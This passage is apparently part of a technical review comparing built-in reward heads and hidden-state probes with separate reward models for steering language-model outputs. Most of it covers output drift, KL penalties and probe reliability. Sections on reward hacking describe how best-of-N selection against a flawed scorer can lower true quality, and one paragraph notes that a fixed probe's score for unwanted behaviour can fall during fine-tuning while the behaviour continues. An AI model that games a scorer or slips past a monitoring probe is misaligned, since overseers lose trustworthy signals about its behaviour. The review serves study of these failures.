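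Training a separate guide can take more GPU time than training the model it replaces. Rashid and colleagues argue that reward models need fewer resources to train than DPO or PPO, but in their own tests FaRMA's guide took more GPU time than DPO. For summarisation, the guide took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one. For dialogue, the figures were 440 and 152 GPU-minutes. The DPO runs used LoRA, which may explain part of the difference. The DPO models also generated text as fast as the unsteered ones, while FaRMA was slower. FaRMA's practical advantage in these tests was that developers could change the reward without changing the base model.

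## Does adding a head change what the model would have written?

A built-in head can change a model's output in two ways. First, training the head may alter weights that the language-model head also depends on, which unintentionally shifts the next-token probabilities even if nobody uses the new head. Second, the decoding rule intentionally uses the head's predictions to favour some tokens or answers over others.

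| | Head not used | Head used in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone and language-model head frozen | Same output as the original model | Intended change only |
| Backbone trained along with the head | Unintended change only | Both kinds of change |

### Why an unused head on a frozen model changes nothing

Adding a reward head does not change the next-token probabilities if the backbone and the language-model head keep their original weights. The reward head uses the same hidden states as the language-model head, but its output does not feed into the logits or any later layer. Given the same random numbers, the model therefore writes the same text, apart from rare rounding differences if the extra computation changes the order of the GPU's arithmetic.

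Using the head to choose between samples can change which answer is returned, even when the model is frozen. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the head always scores correct answers above incorrect ones. With best-of-2, the returned answer is correct 84% of the time, although each sample still has a 60% chance of being correct.

A probe that only reads hidden states does not change the model's output distribution. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) states that inserting probes disturbs this distribution, and gives an equation in which the language-modelling loss rises in proportion to the probe's weight in training. The paper assumes this relationship rather than measuring it, and the equation can only apply when the probe's loss also trains weights inside the model.

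### Setting DIRECTOR's steering strength to zero

Setting γ, the weight of DIRECTOR's classifier head, to zero removes the classifier from decoding but doesn't restore the original model, because both training losses have changed the backbone. In some experiments, Arora and colleagues found that the language-model head had slightly higher perplexity than the original model, presumably because the two tasks compete for the same weights. They think the problem might disappear in larger models.

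Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's output changes, because it depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the words in a test text. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally common in some context. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has the same perplexity there as one that gives them 0.2 and 0.6, but the first model writes "tea" more often than the second.

The best safety model used a γ of 0.2 in training and 5 in generation. The low training value should limit how much the classifier changes the shared weights, and so limit the unintended change in what the model writes. The high generation value makes the intended steering strong.

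### What masking reserved tokens does

Before sampling, ZIP-RC sets the probabilities of its reserved tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If the reserved tokens have a total probability of m, rescaling multiplies every other token's probability by 1/(1 − m), so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same.

For example, training might leave the reserved tokens with 40% of the probability and three ordinary tokens with 36%, 18% and 6%. After masking, the ordinary tokens have 60%, 30% and 10%, as they would if the reserved tokens didn't exist. The reserved tokens had almost no probability in the original model, so masking them causes no noticeable drift. Any noticeable drift must come from changes in the ordinary tokens' logits.

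Manvi and colleagues also tested ZIP-RC-Lite, a version that trains only the language-model head. The prediction loss depends only on the reserved tokens' logits, each of which comes from its own row of the head's matrix. The rows for ordinary tokens receive no gradient, so they don't change unless the optimiser applies weight decay. With the reserved tokens masked, ZIP-RC-Lite should therefore give ordinary tokens the same probabilities as the original model.

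### The price of freezing

Freezing the language model preserves its original text distribution, but it can make the head less accurate. Arora and colleagues compared DIRECTOR with a version in which they trained only the classifier head. The dialogue model had 400 million parameters, and the repetition test used GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million.

| | Base model | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone |
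|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 0.607 | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| Replies without contradiction | 0.770 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Repeated three-token sequences (lower is better) | 14.96 | 3.98 | 2.05 to 2.40 |
| F1 in ordinary conversation, safety model | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| F1 in ordinary conversation, contradiction model | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.171 |

The frozen version kept 57% of the improvement in safety, about 85% of the reduction in repetition and 95% of the reduction in contradictions. Arora and colleagues conclude that freezing does not work well, but the frozen version still produced more safe replies than the reranker or PACER, which both needed a separate guide.

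The F1 scores for word overlap show no sign that training the backbone harmed ordinary conversation. In the contradiction test, the version with a trained backbone matched the base model, and the version with a frozen backbone scored slightly lower. Only the decoding rule can make the frozen version's text differ from the base model's, so steering with a weaker classifier may have done a little more harm than changing the shared weights, though the differences are too small to be sure.

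ZIP-RC lost more from freezing. The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B.

| | ZIP-RC | ZIP-RC-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted distribution of reward and length (total variation) | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Finished answers classified correctly | 88% | 71% |
| Wrong answers caught | 82% | 12% |

ZIP-RC-Lite's 71% accuracy is only slightly better than it would get by calling every answer correct. Together, the published scores imply that about a third of the answers were wrong, so calling them all correct would give an accuracy of about 67%.

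ZIP-RC-Lite also predicted similar distributions for different prompts and overestimated how much the reward would vary between samples. A wide spread of rewards makes another sample look worthwhile, so the procedure drew too many when the penalty counted only computation. When the penalty was mostly for waiting time, ZIP-RC-Lite still improved substantially on the baselines. Manvi and colleagues suggest that even rough predictions are good enough for dropping overlong answers.

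### Better heads for frozen backbones

DIRECTOR's frozen version and ZIP-RC-Lite both apply a linear layer to the last hidden state, so some of the loss may come from the simple head rather than the frozen backbone. Arora and colleagues mention preliminary experiments that gave the classifier extra layers or its own copies of the last few layers. Either change could make the classifier more accurate while the original layers stay frozen, but it would use more memory and run more slowly.

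*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) compared the two factors directly. Its reward model scores questions about research papers for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. It uses gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and averages the hidden states of the last 50 tokens.

| Average accuracy | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward head | 65% | 67% |
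| Transformer head | 72% | 73% |

The larger head improved accuracy by 6 or 7 points, while training the backbone added only 1 or 2. This was a separate reward model, so nobody needed to preserve its text, but the comparison is also relevant to built-in heads. The dataset had only 572 annotated questions, and training the backbone might have helped more with a larger one.

How developers train the head also matters. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tests probes that detect hallucinations from stored hidden states, mainly on models of about 7 billion parameters. In a further test on three instruction-tuned models, a suitable penalty on large weights raised a simple probe's AUC from 0.935 to 0.957. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucination.) Another type of probe improved from 0.889 to 0.921. The higher figures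 are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever layer worked best. But the gains from the penalty alone suggest that a poorly trained head can make a frozen backbone look less informative than it is.

### Keeping a trained backbone close to the original

If developers do train the backbone, they can penalise changes in its predictions. ZIP-RC's training loss is

prediction loss + α · KL(p ‖ p_new),

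where p is the original model's next-token distribution and p_new is the current one. The penalty is largest when the new model takes probability away from tokens that the original often writes. With α = 10, the divergence settled at about 0.005. Without the penalty, the distribution eventually drifted away from the original.

Direct Preference Heads instead penalise changes in the weights themselves. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović add the term

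(β/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ contains the current weights and θ₀ the old ones. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and so away from what the model learned in pretraining. This version pulls them back to their old values and doesn't need the original model's predictions. However, distance between weights is only a rough guide to changes in the text. A small change in one weight can affect many predictions, while a larger change elsewhere may have almost no effect.

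LoRA keeps its trained additions, called adapters, separate from the original weights, so switching them off restores the original model exactly. But a head trained with adapters depends on the hidden states that the adapters produce. To keep the original model's text and still use that head, a system has to process each answer twice, once without the adapters to write it and once with them to score it.

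Developers can also prevent the reward loss from changing the backbone. The recommender system of Yang and colleagues does this with stopped gradients, so the head learns from the hidden states without altering them. A very large β then switches off the reward and recovers the original generator, whereas setting γ = 0 in DIRECTOR leaves a backbone that training the head has already changed. Stopping the gradient is less restrictive than freezing the backbone because the generator can still learn from its own loss, but the head must then adapt to hidden states that change during training.

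### General ability before and after

The most detailed measurement of unintended change comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their linear probe estimates, for each token, the probability that it belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar detail. It reads a layer close to the end of the model. In some versions they also train LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe, with the loss

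(1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · regularisation loss.

The regularisation loss is either the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence from the original model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the probe's predictions unused:

| Version | Average KL per token | Win rate against the original | MMLU accuracy | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
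| Adapters, no regularisation | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The win rate comes from GPT-4.1, which compared each version's answers with the original model's on a set of difficult prompts. Without regularisation, the adapters made the probe more accurate but clearly damaged the model's general ability. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.5, they kept about 90% of the AUC gain and caused no measurable harm.

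The 52.8% win rate is weak evidence that the model improved. With λ = 0.9999, the penalty makes up almost the whole loss and should keep the model very close to the original, yet the win rate was 46.3%. The win rate therefore seems to vary by a few points even between nearly identical models.

The next-token loss gave less predictable results. It measures only the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the training text, while the KL penalty compares the model's whole distribution with the original one. A model can therefore fit the training text better and still move away from its original predictions. Obeso and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting, and a larger λ did not reliably reduce the divergence.

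Some unintended changes looked useful. With light regularisation and a probe on the last layer, the adapted models sometimes wrote more cautiously. Asked about a referee, Llama 3.3 70B confidently gave a wrong name, while the adapted version gave a wrong answer but added that it could not confirm it. The adapted 8-billion-parameter model cited studies on collagen and then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal.

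The intended change can be much larger. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B abstained whenever the regularised probe scored a token above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the share it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and correct answers from 21% to 10%. The rule changed the outcome for more than half of the questions, even though training included a KL penalty to keep the model's own distribution close to the original.

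### What a low average can hide

In the table above, higher divergence did not always mean worse answers. The version with an average KL of 0.061 won 47.2% of its comparisons, while one with 0.051 won only 32.5%. The average does not show where the changes occur or whether they affect answer quality.

The same average KL divergence per token can come from small changes in wording or from a reversal of meaning. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the new model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence is about 0.005. If this happens at every token, the wording will vary, but the meaning may hardly change. Now suppose the probabilities stay the same at 999 of 1,000 tokens, but at the remaining one the probability of "not" falls from 0.99 to 0.006. The divergence there is about 5, so the average is again about 0.005, but the answer will almost certainly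 have the opposite meaning.

The total divergence also grows with length. An average of 0.005 per token adds up to 5 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, about the same as the upper bound for best-of-400. A model with a "near-zero" per-token divergence can therefore write a long answer quite differently, though not necessarily worse.

The measured change also depends on the test text. ZIP-RC's figure comes from training on mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence about medical advice or casual conversation. Obeso and colleagues used a more general set of 750 prompts, but measured the divergence on answers that the original model had written. Once the new model chooses a different token, it continues from text that this measurement doesn't cover. Reporting the largest divergences as well as the average would help reveal rare changes, and testing finished answers would show whether those changes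 matter.

### Do Direct Preference Heads leave the output alone?

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović say their reward head learns preferences without directly affecting the language-model head's output distribution. This is true of the head itself, because its score isn't used to choose the next token. But their main training procedure updates all the model's parameters using two losses, one of which is a preference loss on the output probabilities.

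That loss is a conservative form of DPO, which here treats each preference label as having a 25% chance of being wrong. With their settings, it is lowest when

log(preferred odds, new / original) = log(0.75/0.25) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83,

where "preferred odds" means the probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the rejected one. In other words, training aims to make these odds about 6.2 times as high as they were. The procedure is therefore meant to change the output distribution. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović present this loss partly as a limit on drift and partly as a nudge towards better answers.

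Their 551-million-parameter model became more accurate on benchmarks after joint training, even when they ignored the reward head. This means the model no longer writes as it did before. They did not test each loss separately, so it is unclear how much of the change came from training the reward head.

The claim does hold for the heads they trained on frozen Qwen1.5 models. With their own model, they froze the backbone after joint training, then trained a new 19-million-parameter head for each group of benchmarks. Each specialised head improved on the general one by less than 0.3 points on its own benchmarks, but the experiment shows that developers can change the backbone once and then add more heads without changing the text distribution again.

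### Can text generation protect the reward head too?

Training a new head can also damage the features that the head needs, which may be why Sareen and colleagues' verification heads did badly. Training the head alone first, then unfreezing the backbone, would reduce this problem because the backbone would not receive updates from an untrained head.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposes a different remedy for separate reward models. Developers usually discard the language-model head when they build one. This method keeps it, so that both heads read the same hidden states, and trains them with the loss

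(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss.

Nobody uses the text such a model generates. The second loss is meant to preserve general features from pretraining, so that the reward head works better on prompts and answers unlike those in its training data.

The results of Obeso and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this idea, because their test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and the proposed benefit is for unfamiliar data. On those test prompts, adding a next-token loss did not improve detection. The AUC was 0.894 without it and 0.888 with λ = 0.5.

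## How far can the steering signal be trusted?

Steering searches for text with a high score, which tests a scorer harder than grading ordinary text does. The score has to stay accurate at its extremes, over long answers and on unfamiliar questions. A built-in head also has to stay accurate when developers change the base model.

### Evidence of extra information in hidden states

The main argument for a built-in head is that the base model may compute signs of an error that never appear in its text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A probe detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.81 at both sizes, while a text-only classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was measurable but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance. Adding the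 probe's score to the text features improved detection, so the probe provides some information that those features lack.

A probe partly detects how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that reuse the same layers several times. In comparisons across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that already included question difficulty. They could still separate two answers to the same question, which best-of-N requires.

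The probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also missed many errors. The researchers generated new continuations from points along each failed solution to test whether the model could still reach a correct answer. Among wrong solutions that remained recoverable to the end, the probe gave 47% a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct, compared with 81% of those that a single step had made unrecoverable. A fresh attempt could succeed in both cases, so a system that resamples only when confidence is low would miss many chances to find a correct answer. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, tended to score the unrecoverable solutions lower than the recoverable ones, so which errors a probe misses depends on its training as well as on the hidden states.

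### Does a separate model make different mistakes?

The best argument for a separate reward model is that it may catch errors the base model tends to miss. It can also be larger than the base model, and developers can audit it once and use it with several generators. The audit stays valid for the same texts while the reward model's weights are unchanged, whereas a head needs a new audit whenever its backbone changes.

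A second scorer is more useful when its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose two scorers each accept 20% of wrong answers, and a system accepts an answer only if both do. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong answers get through. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12% get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% get through, and the second scorer adds nothing.

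There is evidence that language models prompted to judge answers share errors with the models that wrote them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as solvers and verifiers. Verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Across families, the more a verifier's output distribution resembled the solver's, the less its judgements improved the results.

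A high acceptance rate can also mean that a verifier is lenient or that a generator's errors are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) adjusts for both the verifier's leniency and the difficulty of spotting the generator's errors. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to medical questions about images, and all six accepted their own errors more often than the adjustment predicted.

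These results may not carry over to built-in heads. A head shares the base model's hidden states, so it may be missing the same information as the model. But unlike a prompted verifier, it is trained on labelled examples of that model's typical mistakes. No study appears to have directly compared how strongly a head's errors and a separate reward model's errors correlate with the base model's.

An experiment could test whether heads favour errors from their own backbone, since any backbone can process text from another model. Researchers would add the same kind of head to, say, four base models and train every head on the same labelled mixture of answers from all four. Each head would then score all the wrong answers to a new set of questions, and researchers would compare the scores using the adjustment from *Verification Mirage*. They would also train a text-based reward model on the same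 mixture to measure how much a separate model helps. Repeating the test with heads trained only on their own model's answers would show whether familiarity with those errors outweighs any shared blind spot.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even a good scorer overrates some answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours the overrated ones. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the item's value often wins.

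Suppose we sort the answers to a prompt by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The answer that best-of-N returns has an average position of N/(N + 1). Now suppose true quality equals u for the bottom 90% of answers, but the top 10% are worthless texts that the scorer overrates.

| N | Average position by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
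| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as a fall in the true reward beyond some threshold while the score and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising. According to its main theorem, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Steady improvement is therefore possible, although the theorem's title refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking.

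The theorem as printed is too general because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers in the example above had a quality of 1. Average quality would then be 0.50 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 40 and 0.99 at N = 5,000, so it would change direction twice. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, as in the synthetic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues.

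Guo and colleagues did not set out to study reward hacking, but their accuracy figures include examples of decline with larger N:

| Task and base model | Scorer | One answer | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd-7B | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | SWIFT | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | EurusRM-7B as released | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
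| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | EurusRM-7B fine-tuned | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | SWIFT | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

Using the released EurusRM-7B to choose among 64 samples gave less than half the accuracy of a single answer. Fine-tuning the same reward model on matching data removed the decline, so its size and separate backbone were not the cause. SWIFT showed no decline, but its training data matched the test, and 64 samples are too few to rule out a decline with more samples.

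### Hedging against reward hacking

Khalaf and colleagues respond by limiting how hard the procedure selects for the score. The simplest hedge is a smaller N. Another is soft best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(r_i / λ). A small λ almost always returns the highest-scoring answer, while a large one chooses nearly at random. (Their λ is the inverse of this one.)

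They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which sets N for each prompt to one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. Adjusting μ changes the strength of selection smoothly, while best-of-N can only change it in whole-number steps of N. When scores are converted to positions between 0 and 1, the output of Best-of-Poisson is very close to the tilted distribution, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 at the same average score. This result does not apply to the original rewards.

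Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both the ordinary score and the true reward. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which

∫ true(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where true(u) is the average true reward at position u. This is the point where a small increase in N no longer changes the average true reward. In the first example above, the solution is 2.6, which rounds to 3. If the curve can turn more than once, the method may find the wrong turning point, so it is safer to check the average reward at several values of N.

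In the synthetic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers that Pythia-1.4B generated for one summarisation prompt. They made the true reward fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring answers. From about 50 samples onwards, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, even when this change affected only the top 5% of answers.

A second experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. In some cases, 25% of the labels were wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied both the preferences and the "true" reward. Reward hacking occurred in some runs, and tuning stopped it at or near the peak in true reward. When a scorer was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it. These experiments measure agreement with another reward model, which could also be flawed.

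The theory does not depend on where the score comes from, so it also covers a built-in head that selects among finished answers. HedgeTune would work there too, with correctness labels as the true reward. But Khalaf and colleagues tested only separate reward models. Their best-of-N results also do not cover steering every token with an imperfect prefix value or moving hidden states towards a higher score.

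Good calibration offers limited protection against accuracy falling as more samples are drawn. Accuracy could not fall if, for each prompt, a higher score always meant a higher chance of being correct, but calibration does not guarantee this. The usual tests also include few answers with scores as high as those that selection favors. With best-of-64, half of all selected answers come from the top 1.1% by score, which is only five or six answers in a test set of 500.

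### Small errors over many tokens

Token-by-token steering has a further problem, because small errors can build up over a long answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse this with the exponential form of the soft value,

v(s) = E[exp(r / λ) | s].

When the goal is only to meet a requirement, steering methods such as FUDGE use the probability of meeting it. Whichever values a method uses, it reproduces the desired distribution only if those values are exact.

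In their first example, the base model chooses each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and the answer must not contain c. An exact scorer would make a and b equally likely. If the learned value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, the steered model chooses a with probability 0.524. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is then 0.19 for answers of 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every answer still meets the requirement, so the error here distorts the mix of answers without lowering the reward.

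In the second example, the reward estimate is always one token late. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and ideal steering would choose 1 with probability 0.73. But the late estimate gives every candidate token the same score, so steering leaves the probability at 0.5. A real head could have a similar delay if an error becomes visible in the hidden states only a few tokens later.

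Their remedy, called VGB, lets the procedure delete tokens. Write v̂ for the learned value. From prefix s, the procedure gives each possible move a weight:

- adding token z has weight p(z | s) · v̂(s + z)
- deleting the last token has weight v̂(s).

The procedure stays where it is half the time and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value v̂(s) of 0.6, and the two possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and lead to values of 0.1 and 0.3. Deleting the last token has a weight of 0.6, and adding the next tokens has weights of 0.05 and 0.15, so when the procedure moves, it deletes 75% of the time. The low values ahead suggest that the current prefix was overrated. If the values were exact, deletion would still make up half of the moves.

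The weights are chosen so that errors in the values of unfinished prefixes affect how long the procedure takes, but not its long-run distribution over finished answers. Multiplying all the weights at s by p(s), the base probability of the whole prefix, makes the weight for moving from s to s + z equal to p(s + z) · v̂(s + z), which is also the weight for moving back. In the long run, the procedure therefore visits each finished answer y in proportion to p(y) · v̂(y). If the exact reward is available for finished answers, this is the tilted distribution.

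Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the procedure comes close to the correct distribution if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. In their analysis, however, the number of steps needed to finish an answer grows at least as fast as the square of its length. A 1,000-token answer would take on the order of a million steps. Treating it as 20 blocks of 50 tokens would reduce this to about 400, although each block takes more work to sample.

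A second theorem needs only a bound on average relative errors, not exact final rewards. It gives the weaker guarantee that the procedure will not make most of the desired answers extremely unlikely. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no efficient method can guarantee good results based only on a small mean squared error in the estimated soft value. Developers often train value heads with squared error, so a low test loss does not rule out serious steering errors.

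Some scorers avoid the build-up of errors without backtracking. If the learned values are exact for some reward other than the intended one, each prefix value equals the average of the values after it, and errors do not grow with length. The probability ratio between a trained model and the base model it started from has this property, which could explain why Liu, Zhou and colleagues found such ratios better than a trained prefix scorer for choosing single tokens. A separately trained value head is not guaranteed to have this property.

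The experiments support the theory on small tasks. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, guided by a built-in head that predicted value from the model's pooled hidden states. The experiment compared backtracking with ordinary token-by-token steering, and both methods could check the true reward at the end. Over 20 runs, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 with token-by-token steering. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same (37.4% and 37.0%). Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each run at the first finished answer, which can bias the result. They acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

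Backtracking would be more efficient if a head could show where a solution went wrong. However, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* found that no single probe located the decisive step more accurately than a rule that used only the solution's length to predict a late step.

### Unfamiliar questions and prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested correctness probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using questions unlike the probes' training data. Each cell shows the AUC, then the expected calibration error.

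| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| The same dataset | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but the probe trained on GSM8K was close to chance on logic puzzles, where even the probe trained on those puzzles was weak. On the harder AIME problems, the logic-puzzle probe ranked answers as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. A developer could still use such a probe to compare answers, but would need labelled answers from the new task before relying on a threshold such as 0.9.

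Zhang and colleagues varied subject and difficulty but not language. It is still unknown how well a head trained on answers in one language works in another.

Changing the prompt can also make a probe less reliable, even if the base model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), linear probes that predicted labels from hidden states had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted it. Padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so the new prompt's content can't fully explain the result. Developers who change a system prompt should therefore test the head again.

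### After developers retrain the base model

Retraining a model changes its hidden states, so the head's weights may no longer fit them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes on a model during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe trained on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, avoiding about half of the drop.

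The decline can be more severe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Much of the information was still in the model's hidden states but arranged differently. Fitting a linear map between the old and new models' hidden states for the same texts restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, without labels. This repair requires hidden states from the old model and can't recover information that the new model no longer represents.

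The danger is greater when the probe provides the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score for an unwanted behaviour can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour continues. The study therefore also tests probes that developers update or retrain after each change to the model.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that adapts the reward model throughout the generator's training. R2M gives an 8-billion-parameter reward model access to the generator's last-layer hidden states. An attention layer combines these states with the reward model's own final vector, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward. After each generator update, R2M updates only the attention layer and the head. It uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to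 each prompt as the preferred and rejected ones, so it needs no new human labels.

The table shows how often each version chose the better answer on the test part of UltraFeedback:

| Reward model | With Qwen2.5-3B | With Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, text only | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| With hidden states, before training | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| With hidden states, after continual updates | 77.4% | 78.6% |

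Unadapted hidden states made the reward model worse, and continual updates made it better. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a trained head would decay if the updates stopped. Because the reward model was used for training, the experiment is only indirect evidence about steering at inference time.

A text-only reward model avoids the mismatch in hidden states, but retraining the generator can still make it write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Both kinds of scorer therefore need new tests after the generator is retrained, but a head can fail even on texts it used to score correctly.

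### Do the two signals work better together?

Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT with separate reward models in two ways. The first rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The second takes the worse of each answer's two ranks and returns the answer whose worse rank is best. If SWIFT ranks answer A first and the reward model ranks it fifth, while both rank B second, the second method returns B. This guards against choosing an answer that only one scorer scores too highly.

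Guo and colleagues suggest that the combination raised accuracy on some datasets because the two scorers detect different types of errors. They did not test this explanation directly, and averaging two noisy scores can help even when both scorers have the same systematic weaknesses.

The results of Huang and colleagues also favour combining text with hidden states. They used each reward model to train Llama 3 8B and compared the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 28.4% with the ordinary reward model, 31.0% when only its scoring head was continually updated, and 34.5% with R2M. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, which suggests that the hidden states contributed useful information. But R2M also has an extra trainable layer, so its gain over updating the scoring head alone may not come entirely from the hidden states.

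A stricter test would compare three pairs of scorers at the same N: a head and a separate reward model, two heads, and two separate reward models. If the mixed pair improved most after accounting for each scorer's accuracy, that would be evidence that hidden states and text reveal different errors.
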